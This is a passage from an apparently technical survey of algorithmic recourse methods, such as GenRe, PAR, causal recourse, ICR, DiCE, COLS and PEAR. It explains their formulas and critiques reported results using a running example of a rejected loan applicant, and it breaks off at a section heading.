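The autoencoder learns about applicants in general and never practises finding recourse. Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi (2025), in *From Search to Sampling*, train a model called GenRe on that task directly. The ideal answer, in their formulation, minimises

λ × cost(x, x′) − log P(x′ | accepted)

among profiles that are more likely than not to be accepted. The first term favours small changes and the second favours profiles that are common among accepted people.

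No dataset lists the best recourse for each rejected person, so Garg and colleagues make training pairs for GenRe by matching each rejected person with an accepted one. They choose the accepted person at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost), from those who were accepted in the data and whom their classifier also approves with high confidence. With λ at 5, someone at a distance of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.37 and someone at 0.6 gets 0.05, so if these are the only two candidates, the closer one is chosen 88% of the time. Unlike other generators, which learn from people paired with optimal actions, GenRe learns only from pairs of people.

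GenRe then learns to take a rejected profile and generate an accepted one, feature by feature. For a new applicant, it generates ten profiles and returns the one that the classifier accepts with the highest confidence, with no further search.

Garg and colleagues compared GenRe with other methods on three datasets. Their score, which has a maximum of 2, adds the share of valid recommendations to the share that aren't outliers, then subtracts the cost divided by the number of features. CRUDS is another method based on an autoencoder. "Nearest accepted person" copies the closest person from the same group that GenRe learns from.

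| Method | Adult income | Reoffending | FICO home equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues) | 1.24 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| C-CHVAE | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| CRUDS | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.37 |
| Nearest accepted person | 1.71 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| GenRe | 1.93 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

The low scores for gradient search come partly from the set-up. A random forest served as the lender's model, but the generators could use only a neural network that agreed with it 70% to 77% of the time. Only 35% to 59% of the profiles from gradient search passed the random forest. A lender searching its own model wouldn't have this problem, so the comparison is more relevant to people without access to the lender's model.

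The nearest accepted person is a harder baseline to beat. It scored about the same as GenRe on two datasets and required smaller changes on all three. GenRe had a clear advantage only on the income data, where 100% of its recommendations were valid, compared with 85% for the nearest person. The score also gives little weight to the size of the change. On the home equity data, the average change was 2.01 for GenRe and 1.57 for the nearest person, but the score divides this by the 21 features, which shrinks the difference to 0.02 points.

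### PAR: exact likelihoods

An autoencoder can only approximate how likely a profile is. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) uses probabilistic circuits, which compute a model's likelihoods exactly through sums and products. Suppose 70% of accepted borrowers belong to a group in which half earn at least 50, and 80% have a savings account. In the other 30%, the shares are 10% and 40%. If income and savings are independent within each group, the probability that an accepted borrower meets both conditions is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.292.

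PAR looks for the most likely accepted profile that meets limits on what may change. Closeness to the original profile is one of these limits rather than the goal. To avoid solving this problem for every applicant, Sabu and colleagues train a neural network to propose a profile. A short local search then repairs proposals that fail and reverses unnecessary changes.

The network receives the applicant's immutable features, the likelihood of the current profile, and a summary of how far away and how likely the nearest accepted profiles are. The local search matters because the network doesn't receive the changeable features directly. On the Adult income data, the search cut the average number of changed features from 4.8 to 3.3.

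The table compares PAR, including the local search, with FACE and LiCE, an integer program that also accounts for likelihood. Distance is the L1 distance scaled by the MAD.

| Dataset | Method | Valid | Obeys limits | Distance | Features changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | FACE | 100% | 57% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 7.1 s |
| | LiCE | 92% | 92% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 17.7 s |
| | PAR | 98% | 100% | 6.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 s |
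| German credit | FACE | 100% | 40% | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.2 s |
| | LiCE | 99% | 99% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 s |
| | PAR | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 s |
| Give Me Some Credit | FACE | 9% | 4% | 17.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 s |
| | LiCE | 6% | 4% | 15.2 | 5.2 | 122.5 s |
| | PAR | 99% | 100% | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 s |

PAR was the fastest of the three and the only one that worked reliably on all the datasets. On German credit, though, LiCE's recommendations were less than a tenth as far from the original profile as PAR's, which is probably worth two more seconds of waiting to an applicant.

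Sabu and colleagues also report higher likelihoods for PAR than for the other methods, but the figures aren't comparable. PAR sorts numerical features into ranges, and the researchers measured its likelihood and validity on those ranges. For the other methods, they used the original values.

### Follow the Herd: what people did next

FACE and the generative models above learn from snapshots of different people. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, use histories that record the same people year after year. They assume that a step is easy if people in the same position often take it, and define its cost as proportional to

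−log P(next state | current state)

Their method, DDAR, estimates these probabilities with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible next state. At each stage, a gradient from the lender's classifier pushes the result towards approval. Running the model repeatedly gives a plan that covers several years.

Madaan and Bedathur tested DDAR on two invented datasets, about loans and graduate admissions, and on Adult income records extended with simulated later years. They gave no method a cost function or a list of immutable features, then scored every recommendation with hand-written rules. On the loan data, DDAR's average cost was 1.25, compared with 68.5 to 107 for four other methods, including DiCE and FACE.

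The scoring rules explain much of this gap. They add 100 whenever a recommendation doesn't raise the person's age, since any change takes time. DDAR avoids this penalty because it learns from histories in which everyone gets a year older. In the paper's example of a 29-year-old software developer, DiCE recommends becoming a scientist with more education but leaves the age at 29, so the rules add 100 for the unchanged age and nothing for the new career. The experiment shows that histories can replace some handwritten rules, but not that DDAR would beat methods that have those rules.

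DDAR can also recommend figures that don't add up. In a sample history from the loan data, each year's bank balance is roughly the previous balance plus that year's cash flow. The developer starts with 83,000, and DDAR recommends a cash flow of 22,000 and a balance of 127,000, when the balance should be about 105,000.

### When the common route is closed

Reliability is a good reason to prefer dense regions, regardless of effort. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where training data is sparse, so a borrower who follows advice into such a region may get the loan and then default. Density is therefore reasonable evidence about whether to trust the model's approval.

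Data density is much weaker evidence about what a particular person can do than about whether a counterfactual resembles a real applicant. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) says that density constraints "only assist in verifying that a counterfactual could be some observed person". It also warns that the data may be densest around an ethnic majority, which would give minorities worse explanations.

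FACE's weights show how this can happen. Suppose most successful borrowers are employees who got a raise, and a few are freelancers who paid off debt. The route through higher income has a length of 2 and a density of 0.45, so its weight is 1.6. The route through lower debt is half as long, but its density is 0.05, so its weight is 3.0. FACE chooses the route with the lower weight, so it would advise even a freelancer, who has no employer, to get a raise.

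A generator can reduce this problem by learning only from similar people. FACE can remove edges between groups, and C-CHVAE takes immutable features into account. But smaller groups provide less data, and if the bank rarely lent to freelancers, there will be few approved freelancers to learn from. Density also can't show whether changing one feature will change another, which requires a causal model.

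Histories have a similar weakness. If 30% of people in the applicant's position get a raise within a year and 2% open a savings account, −log P gives the raise a difficulty of 1.2 and the account 3.9. Yet opening the account takes the applicant half as much effort as earning 10 more. The histories can't show whether few people open one because it is difficult or because they don't know it would help.

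## Causal effects between features: the minimal interventions of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera

Most of the generators described so far let each feature change on its own. When they raise the invented loan applicant's income by 10, the debt stays at 10, although many people who earn more use some of the money to pay off debt. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, objected that such advice can demand too much effort or fail. They proposed searching for the cheapest action while accounting for how changing one feature changes others.

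In their example of failure, a team wants a better rice harvest. A counterfactual might describe the same paddy at a higher altitude but at the same temperature. But every 100 metres of height might lower the temperature by 1°C, so a team that moves uphill gets a colder field than the one in the counterfactual, and the harvest may be no better.

### Equations for how features arise

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per feature, that state how other features and unobserved factors produce it. Suppose the applicant's debt follows

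debt = u − 0.2 × income

where u stands for everything else that affects debt, such as rent or help from family. Nothing else in this model affects income or the savings account, so their equations contain only unobserved factors. A causal graph shows the same structure as arrows between features, here a single arrow from income to debt.

The equation works in one direction only. A raise of 10 cuts the debt by 2, but paying off debt doesn't raise anyone's income, even if people with low debts tend to earn more. The bank's records show the correlation but not which feature affects the other.

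An intervention replaces a feature's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. With A for a set of interventions and x(A) for the profile after their effects have spread, the recourse problem becomes

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x(A)) = +1 and A is feasible

The cost covers only the features that the person acts on, so knock-on changes are free. Karimi and colleagues compute x(A) in three steps taken from the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models. Take the plan of opening the account and raising income to 47.14:

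1. Infer the applicant's unobserved factors from the current profile. Since 10 = u − 0.2 × 40, u is 18.
2. Apply the intervention by setting income to 47.14 and savings to 1.
3. Recompute the affected features. Debt becomes 18 − 0.2 × 47.14, or 8.57, and the score is exactly 0.

The first step tailors the result to the person. Someone with the same income but a debt of 14 would have a u of 22, and would still owe 12.57 after the same raise.

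Each extra unit of income now adds 0.05 points directly and 0.02 through lower debt. The table compares the cheapest plans with and without the effect of income on debt.

| Plan | Features independent | Cost | Income lowers debt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and income | Income +10 | 1.5 | Income +7.1 | 1.21 |
| Income only | Income +20 | 2.0 | Income +14.3 | 1.43 |
| Account and debt | Debt −5 | 1.75 | Debt −5 | 1.75 |
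| Debt only | Debt −10 | 2.5 | Debt −10 | 2.5 |

The original advice, to open the account and earn 10 more, would still get the applicant the loan, but the score would be 0.2 and almost 3 of the extra 10 would be unnecessary. If each extra unit of income instead added 0.2 of debt, perhaps because a better job requires a car, the same advice would leave the score at −0.2 and the bank would reject the application.

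### Why the causal plan never costs more

Karimi and colleagues first show that, apart from special cases, a person who follows ordinary advice ends up with the profile it describes only if none of the features they change affects any other feature. To match the original counterfactual exactly, the applicant would have to earn 10 more and deliberately keep the debt at 10.

The causal problem is to find the feasible intervention that flips the decision at the lowest cost. If the action read off the nearest counterfactual is feasible and flips the decision, it is one of the candidates, so it can't cost less than the best one.

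This result requires the true causal model, and both plans must use the same cost function and set of feasible interventions. It doesn't guarantee a lower cost. The two plans that don't change income cost the same in both halves of the table, because neither account nor debt affects any other feature.

The size of any saving also depends on whether the cost includes knock-on changes. In the applicant's plan, 1.43 of the raise goes towards the debt. If that takes as much effort as any other repayment, the plan costs 1.57 instead of 1.21, which is still less than the 2.0 that the original advice would then cost.

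### Salaries, savings and German credit

In the paper's first example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. If the two features are independent, the person needs either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these are enough. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in their data, which makes the raise about half as large a change as saving $5,000 directly.

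They also used four features from the German credit data: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. They fitted the causal equations by linear regression and adapted MACE, the solver-based generator for trees and other models, to search for interventions. One 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary counterfactual required him to wait six years. The causal version required him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort than the ordinary counterfactual.

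For 50 rejected people, ordinary advice required an average of 39% more effort than causal advice when the classifier was logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These differences were calculated from the fitted equations, and nobody followed the advice to test whether a smaller loan led to a shorter repayment period.

The man couldn't set the repayment period directly, but like a credit score, it could still change. If a feature must never change, the generator also has to rule out actions on anything that affects it, directly or indirectly.

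The effect of an action also depends on whether it adds to a feature's value or fixes it. Suppose the applicant earns 10 more and also pays off 5 of debt. If the 5 comes on top of the repayments that the raise makes possible, the debt falls by 7 in total and the score rises by 1.2. If the applicant instead brings the debt to 5 and keeps it there, the score rises by 1.0. Karimi and colleagues support both forms, but someone has to choose the right one for each feature before the search begins. An insulin injection, for example, can only add to what the body already produces, whereas a greenhouse can hold the temperature fixed regardless of altitude.

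### When nobody knows the equations

Wachter and colleagues did not use a causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build and convey. But they said counterfactuals from such a model might eventually help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment.

Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that any method that recommends actions makes causal assumptions. Treating the features as independent is itself a causal assumption, and usually a wrong one. Their reply is convincing when the output is meant as advice, but less so when the aim is to explain or contest a decision, because what the classifier would have decided given different features doesn't depend on how people come to have them.

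Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues later proved, in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), that if an action affects other features, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations. They constructed two causal models that make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what would happen to one particular person.

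Suppose, in a simpler case, that a lottery decides which applicants take a budgeting course, and afterwards the debts in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The course may change nobody's debt, or it may turn a debt of 10 into 0, a debt of 9 into 1, and so on, down to a debt of 0 that becomes 10. Both explanations fit the data. The loan applicant, who owes 10, gains nothing from the course under the first explanation, but under the second the course clears the debt and the applicant gets the loan. No experiment can show which explanation is true, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the course.

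Even with the true equations, several values of the unobserved factors sometimes fit a person's profile equally well, so the outcome of the action remains uncertain.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for recourse that is likely to work. They offer two methods, both of which require a known causal graph and assume that no unobserved factor affects several features at once.

The first method assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Instead of choosing one function, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions according to how well they fit the data. This gives a range of possible outcomes for the person. The generator accepts an action only if

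average output − k × standard deviation ≥ 0.5

where the output is the classifier's estimated probability of approval and k sets the safety margin. With k at 2, an action with an average output of 0.60 passes if the standard deviation is 0.04, but fails if it is 0.08.

The second method estimates how the action would turn out across a group of people who share all the applicant's features that the action can't affect. If the applicant plans to raise their income, for example, the group might be people of the same age and education. This method doesn't infer the applicant's unobserved factors or assume any form for the equations, but its estimate describes the group, and the applicant may be an exception.

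The researchers tested both methods on loan data simulated from known equations with seven features, so they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. The table gives the share that worked, followed by the average size of the recommended change as a percentage of the features' ranges. Each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Causal knowledge | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
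|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100%, 15.8 | 100%, 11.0 | 100%, 15.2 |
| Best-fitting straight lines | 19%, 15.4 | 80%, 11.0 | 94%, 15.6 |
| Best-fitting curves | 41%, 15.6 | 87%, 11.1 | 92%, 15.1 |
| Gaussian process | 100%, 18.0 | 100%, 11.7 | 100%, 16.3 |
| Similar people | 94%, 23.7 | 95%, 12.0 | 100%, 17.9 |

With logistic regression, four in five people who followed the straight-line advice would have been rejected again. The Gaussian process prevented this but required modestly larger changes. Part of its advantage probably comes from the safety margin, which the two best-fit methods didn't have. An action that stops exactly at the decision boundary fails if its effects are even slightly overestimated.

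The group method did best in a separate test on three features, where the noise didn't simply add to the other causes. Its recommendations always worked, compared with 95% of those from the Gaussian process and 70% of those from the best-fitting curves. Karimi and colleagues also suggest the group method when the unobserved factors may change between loan applications. If those factors are lasting traits of the person, the individual method makes more sense.

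Neither method accounts for how long an effect takes. Beretta argues that causal recourse may therefore favour early causes such as education, which influence many later features but take years to change. In a simulated credit model, spending one unit of cost on education raised the credit score by 0.181, compared with 0.137 for income, so a generator would recommend more education even to someone who needed a loan that year.

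The result depends on equations that Beretta chose. Under the equations from the seven-feature test above, education had no measurable effect and income had the largest. Omitting time is a problem whichever equations are used, and Beretta proposes attaching a response time to each arrow in the graph. A generator could then add the waiting time to the cost, or exclude any action that wouldn't take effect before the applicant's deadline.

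### Getting accepted without getting better

The causal generators above model how features affect one another, but they still search for changes that flip the classifier's decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the prediction, from improvement, a change in the outcome being predicted. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid. Cough drops can lower a visitor's predicted risk by hiding a symptom, but they don't make infection less likely, whereas vaccination does.

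Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse can both recommend the cough drops. König and colleagues call this gaming the predictor. They argue that a lender commits itself to wrong decisions if it promises to honour such advice. If it makes no promise, they argue, it may let people waste their effort, because a later model might not take the change into account.

Their method, ICR, replaces the condition on the decision with one on the outcome:

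minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(good outcome after a) ≥ γ

Here γ is the required probability of improvement, such as 95%. As long as every action takes effort, ICR recommends changing only causes of the outcome, because changing anything else would not improve it. Like the probabilistic methods above, ICR has an individual version that needs the full equations and a version for groups of similar people that needs only the causal graph, provided there are no hidden common causes.

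Suppose that organised people at the invented bank tend to open savings accounts and to repay their loans, but opening an account doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. The lowest-cost causal plan would then get half of its points from gaming. ICR would leave the account out. If the raise of 14.3 sufficiently improves the applicant's chance of repaying, ICR would recommend that instead, at a cost of 1.43 rather than 1.21.

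Improvement doesn't automatically lead to acceptance, but König and colleagues show how one can imply the other. Suppose the classifier's scores remain accurate after people act, so that the average score among those who follow the advice equals γ. Let t be the score needed for approval and η the share who get approved. Nobody who is approved scores above 1, and nobody who is rejected scores above t, so

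γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

When t is 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice get approved if γ is 0.95, and at least 50% if γ is 0.75.

The scores can remain accurate because ICR acts only on causes. People who get vaccinated on the hospital's advice have the same relationship between symptoms and infection as other vaccinated people, whereas taking cough drops changes that relationship. For the group version, the best possible ordinary classifier is therefore accurate enough on average, provided its training data include profiles like the new ones. The individual version needs a predictor that also uses the person's earlier profile and the action they took.

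König and colleagues compared ICR with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse on four simulated datasets. In the three where gaming was easy, ICR reliably improved people's true outcomes, while the other methods improved almost nobody's. In one of these three, an employer predicted programming skill from degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The other methods produced only recommendations to improve a GitHub profile, for example by submitting more changes to code, while ICR's recommendations were to get a degree or gain experience.

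That advice is much harder for rejected applicants to follow. But applicants who followed ICR were nearly as likely to be accepted by other models trained on the same data, while those who had gamed the first model often weren't. All these results assume correct causal knowledge, which the researchers had because they wrote the equations themselves.

ICR also assumes that the outcome is worth improving. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a predictor performs a morally questionable task. They recommend giving people other explanations alongside ICR's advice, because being told to get vaccinated doesn't help someone contest a high risk rating based on their country of origin.

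### Retraining on people who followed the advice

If many people act on recourse advice, the lender's next dataset will include their changed features. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when the lender keeps retraining on such data. For example, if people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, those accounts stop predicting repayment. The next model gives the accounts less weight, and people who were told to open them gain nothing lasting.

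In their model, each person takes the action that maximises the gain in score minus the cost, including gains that spread through the causal graph. Effects are linear and the cost grows with the square of the change, so there is an exact formula:

a = (κ/2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

Here w is the list of the lender's weights, G contains the total effect of each feature on the others, C contains the costs, and κ measures how easy it is to act. Suppose the loan applicant can change only income and debt. A unit of effort adds 0.7 points if it goes into income, including income's effect on debt, and 0.4 if it goes into debt alone. With κ at 2 and each cost equal to the square of the effort, the formula gives 0.7 units of income and 0.4 of debt, which means earning 7 more and repaying an extra 1.6.

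This raises the score by only 0.65, so the bank would still reject the applicant. The formula balances the score against the cost and has no approval threshold. It also doesn't include the person's own features, so everyone gets the same advice. Another version in the paper requires a set increase in the score but still leaves out those features. The framework is therefore better suited to studying how a population responds than to advising one person.

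Avasarala and colleagues look for a performatively stable model, meaning one that doesn't change when the lender retrains it on people who have responded to it. They prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model if

κ < m / (β × Λ)

where m and β describe the shape of the prediction error as a function of the weights and data, and Λ is larger when actions are cheap or their effects spread strongly. If people can change a lot in response to small changes in the weights, each retraining may overcorrect for the last.

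They tested this on simulated loan data and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On the simulated data, full retraining settled quickly for small values of κ but did not settle at 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, it settled at every value they tried. The proof covers a far narrower range, with κ only up to about 0.00000001. A lender would have to rely on simulations, because actions that easily satisfy the proof's condition would be too small to help anyone.

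Stable models also had lower prediction errors than a model trained as if nobody would respond, and their advantage grew as responding became easier. This result is only indirect evidence about gaming. For the Taiwanese clients, Avasarala and colleagues replaced the record of who defaulted with probabilities from a logistic regression, and they also used regression to estimate each feature's effects. A feature that only predicts default can therefore count as a cause of it, and the experiment can't show whether clients who followed the advice would have become more likely to repay.

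## Costs that differ from person to person: DiCE, COLS and PEAR

Causal methods predict an action's effects more accurately, but like most other generators, they still calculate its cost with a formula that a researcher chose.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that no such formula follows from the data. One reason is that different actions can produce the same change in a feature while affecting other features differently. Someone who needs a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the lender also scores length of employment, an applicant who takes a new job resets it, and may reach the recommended income and still not get the loan. An applicant who waits for a raise lengthens it, so a smaller raise may be enough.

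The time a change takes can also reverse which change is better to recommend. In another of their examples, an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. A raise that takes six months of gruelling work would be pointless, because the applicant would qualify by then anyway, but a better-paid job available now would help someone who needs credit immediately.

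Dividing each change by the feature's spread in the training data doesn't measure effort. Under this scaling, a year in the job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice. Percentile costs have the same weakness, since they also depend on who is in the data.

Even a good estimate of the average cost would be wrong for many people. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. A lender could ask about such plans, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. To respect an applicant's autonomy, the lender would need to know about their health, family and ambitions, but collecting that information invades their privacy, which is part of autonomy. People tell such things to lawyers, who must act in their clients' interest,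 but lenders don't have that duty.

### DiCE: several options that differ

If the lender doesn't know what suits the applicant, it can offer a choice. Random restarts of gradient search can produce several counterfactuals, but many of them may be nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for all the options at once. Their method, DiCE, finds k profiles c₁ to cₖ that minimise

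(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises profiles that the model rejects or only narrowly approves, and the second penalises distance from the person's present profile x. The third rewards variety. K is a table of similarities, in which the entry for each pair of options is

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Identical options have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table to a single number, which for two options at a distance d is 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

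| Distance between two options | Determinant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

With three or more options, one pair of duplicates makes the determinant zero, however different the others are. The average distance between options could still be high despite such a pair.

The determinant rises steeply at first and then flattens, so DiCE gains a lot by separating near-duplicates and little by pushing distinct options further apart. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), which uses the same measure, DiCE's determinant ranged only from 0.89 to 0.99 across four datasets, while the average distance between its options ranged from 8 to 39. The measure remains popular. For example, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) minimises 1 − det(K).

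DiCE uses gradient descent, so the model must be differentiable. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the decision stays favourable. Users can also fix a feature or limit its range.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks trained on four datasets, using 500 people from each. Nearly all of its options were valid and unique, even when they asked for ten. On data from the lender LendingClub, the numerical features of its ten options were up to eleven times as diverse as those from simpler searches. The more diverse options required larger changes, because options that differ widely from one another can't all be close to the same person.

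Some options were useless as advice. One set for the income data included getting married, and one for the bail data included being white. The person has to rule out changes to such features before DiCE can generate better options.

A varied set of options can also miss what matters to the person. The loan applicant's flipset contains six actions. With distance in units of effort and the paper's weights of λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the best pair under DiCE's objective is "open a savings account and earn 10 more" and "open a savings account and pay off 5 of debt". These options are 2.25 apart and have a determinant of 0.91, but an applicant who can't open a savings account can't use either of them.

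### COLS: something cheap for each plausible person

A person carries out only one option, so Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, judge a set by its cheapest option for that person. They don't know the person's costs, so they sample M plausible cost functions and minimise the expected minimum cost of the set S:

EMC(S) = (1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of costᵢ(s)

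The formula takes the lowest cost in the set under each sampled cost function and averages these minimums. Suppose we sample three cost functions for the loan applicant. The first has the original costs. In the second, earning 10 more takes 4 units of effort instead of 1. In the third, opening an account takes 5 units instead of 0.5.

| Action | Original costs | Raise is hard | Account is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
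| Open account, income +10 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Open account, debt −5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| Income +20 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Debt −10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first two actions, which DiCE would choose, have minimum costs of 1.5, 1.75 and 6.0, an average of 3.08. The second and third have minimum costs of 1.75, 1.75 and 2.0, an average of 1.83, the lowest for any pair in the flipset. This pair leaves out the action with the lowest original cost because its two actions together cover more kinds of people.

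Yadav and colleagues generate each cost function by picking a random subset of the changeable features and dividing a total preference of 1 among them. They first compute the cost of changing a feature as a random blend of the percentile shift and the number of steps, such as two steps from high school to a master's degree. They then multiply that cost by 1 − p, where p is the feature's preference.

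The search algorithm COLS starts with a set of options and changes two features of each to create new candidates. It swaps in any candidate that lowers the set's expected minimum cost, so this cost never rises during the search. COLS may still stop before it finds the best possible set.

Yadav and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people with hidden cost functions. Each method could return ten options and query the model 5,000 times. They counted a person as satisfied if at least one option cost less than 1, the cost of the hardest possible change to a single feature.

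| Method | Satisfied, income data | Satisfied, reoffending data |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| FACE, better version | 25.3% | 12.2% |
| Integer programming (Ustun and colleagues) | 49.9% | 65.8% |
| COLS | 72.6% | 82.2% |

COLS had an advantage because the simulated people's hidden cost functions came from the same distribution as its samples. In another test, COLS sampled costs based only on steps while the people's costs depended only on percentiles, or the reverse, and the results hardly changed. But the people's preferences still came from the same procedure COLS used, so the test can't show whether that procedure resembles real preferences.

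A separate comparison gives better evidence for the objective itself. Yadav and colleagues ran one basic search with four objectives. It satisfied 49.8% of the simulated people when it minimised the expected minimum cost, about 10% when it maximised either closeness or sparsity, and none when it maximised diversity, which doesn't ensure that any of the options is easy.

They also asked three undergraduate research assistants with a background in computer science to judge recommendations for 100 synthetic users. The assistants saw each user's features and preference scores and imagined being that user, without knowing which method had produced each recommendation. By majority vote, they preferred COLS for 57% of the users and the integer-programming baseline for 25%. The other 18% counted as no preference. They judged 60% of COLS's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the baseline's.

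The assistants were playing a role, and none of them had to find a new job or work longer hours, so the study shows only that they thought COLS better suited the written preferences. Even in this setting, they found 40% of COLS's recommendations unreasonable.

### PEAR: one question at a time

A generator can also learn about costs by asking. Few people can say how many units of effort a raise would take, but most can say which of two plans they prefer. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, built PEAR around such choices. It starts with a probability distribution over the person's costs, based on the population or on expert opinion. One round works as follows:

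1. Search for plans that flip the decision, using the current average estimate of each cost.
2. Select a small set of them, usually two to four.
3. Ask the person which plan they prefer.
4. Update the distribution so that costs consistent with the answer become more probable.
5. Move to the profile the person would have after the first action in the chosen plan, and start the next round there. If the model approves that profile, return to the original one.

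After the last round, PEAR searches again from the original profile for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

In step 2, PEAR looks for the set of plans from which the person's choice will have the lowest expected cost. If the person always picks the lowest-cost plan, COLS minimises the same quantity. COLS stops once it has found the set, whereas PEAR asks the person to choose from the set and learns from the answer.

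Suppose PEAR considers it equally likely that earning 10 more takes the loan applicant 1 unit of effort or 4. The best pair to show is then "open an account and earn 10 more" and "open an account and pay off 5 of debt", since each is the cheapest plan in one of the two cases. People sometimes choose inconsistently, so PEAR can assume that the probability of picking a plan is proportional to exp(−λ × cost). With λ at 2, the probabilities are:

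| Applicant's choice | If a raise takes 1 unit | If a raise takes 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Account and income | 62% | 0.4% |
| Account and debt | 38% | 99.6% |

If the applicant picks the plan with the raise, the probability that raises are easy for them increases from 50% to 99%, and that plan becomes the recommendation. If they pick the repayment, the probability that raises are hard for them increases only to 73%, because someone who finds raises easy would often choose the repayment too. For that person, the plan with the raise costs 1.5 and the repayment costs 1.75. Further questions can reduce the remaining doubt.

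PEAR's cost formula also lets one feature affect the cost of changing another. A raise may be easier to get for a manager than for a junior employee, and a degree may make a better job easier to get, so the order of the actions matters. A causal model would instead predict how much a degree itself raises income. De Toni and colleagues argue that people can tell a generator how hard a change would be, while causal effects are difficult to establish.

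PEAR was tested on 300 rejected people from each of two datasets, with invented preferences and simulated answers. After ten questions, it had removed between 55% and 91% of the excess cost of a plan based on average preferences. It did best with four options per question and error-free answers. Offering more options reduces the number of questions but gives people more to read, and some questions may touch on sensitive matters.

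On the income data with imperfect answers, PEAR's plans had an average cost of 147 and worked for everyone. FARE, the generator PEAR extends, averaged 286 and found plans for 90% of people. CSCF, an evolutionary algorithm, averaged 154 but found plans for only 78%. Both FARE and CSCF used the population's average preferences, so the comparison measures the benefit of asking people about their preferences as well as the quality of the search. When De Toni and colleagues removed all the links between costs, PEAR's average rose to 173.

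PEAR needs a starting distribution, and a poor one may suit minorities badly. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, do without one. Their method, ReAP, starts with every cost function of the form

cost = (x′ − x)ᵀ A (x′ − x)

where A is an unknown table of weights for the features and for pairs of features. Each answer rules out some of the tables. Suppose the applicant can change only income and debt, and the cost is a × i² + b × r², where i counts tens of extra income and r counts fours of debt repaid. If they would rather earn 20 more than pay off 10, then 4a is at most 6.25b, so a is at most 1.56b. ReAP asks the question whose dividing line passes closest to the centre of the remaining set, so that either answer eliminates a large part of it. If a person's answers contradict one another, it can let a set share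 of them be wrong.

Several tables usually remain after the last question, and ReAP can then choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost across them. This protects the applicant from an unexpectedly hard plan, but may give them a higher-cost one if their real costs are ordinary. With five questions, ReAP's gradient version gave lower-cost recommendations than the search of Wachter and colleagues on three of four datasets, and about as many of its recommendations were valid. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated the preferences, using random tables.

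### When a change is impossible for one person

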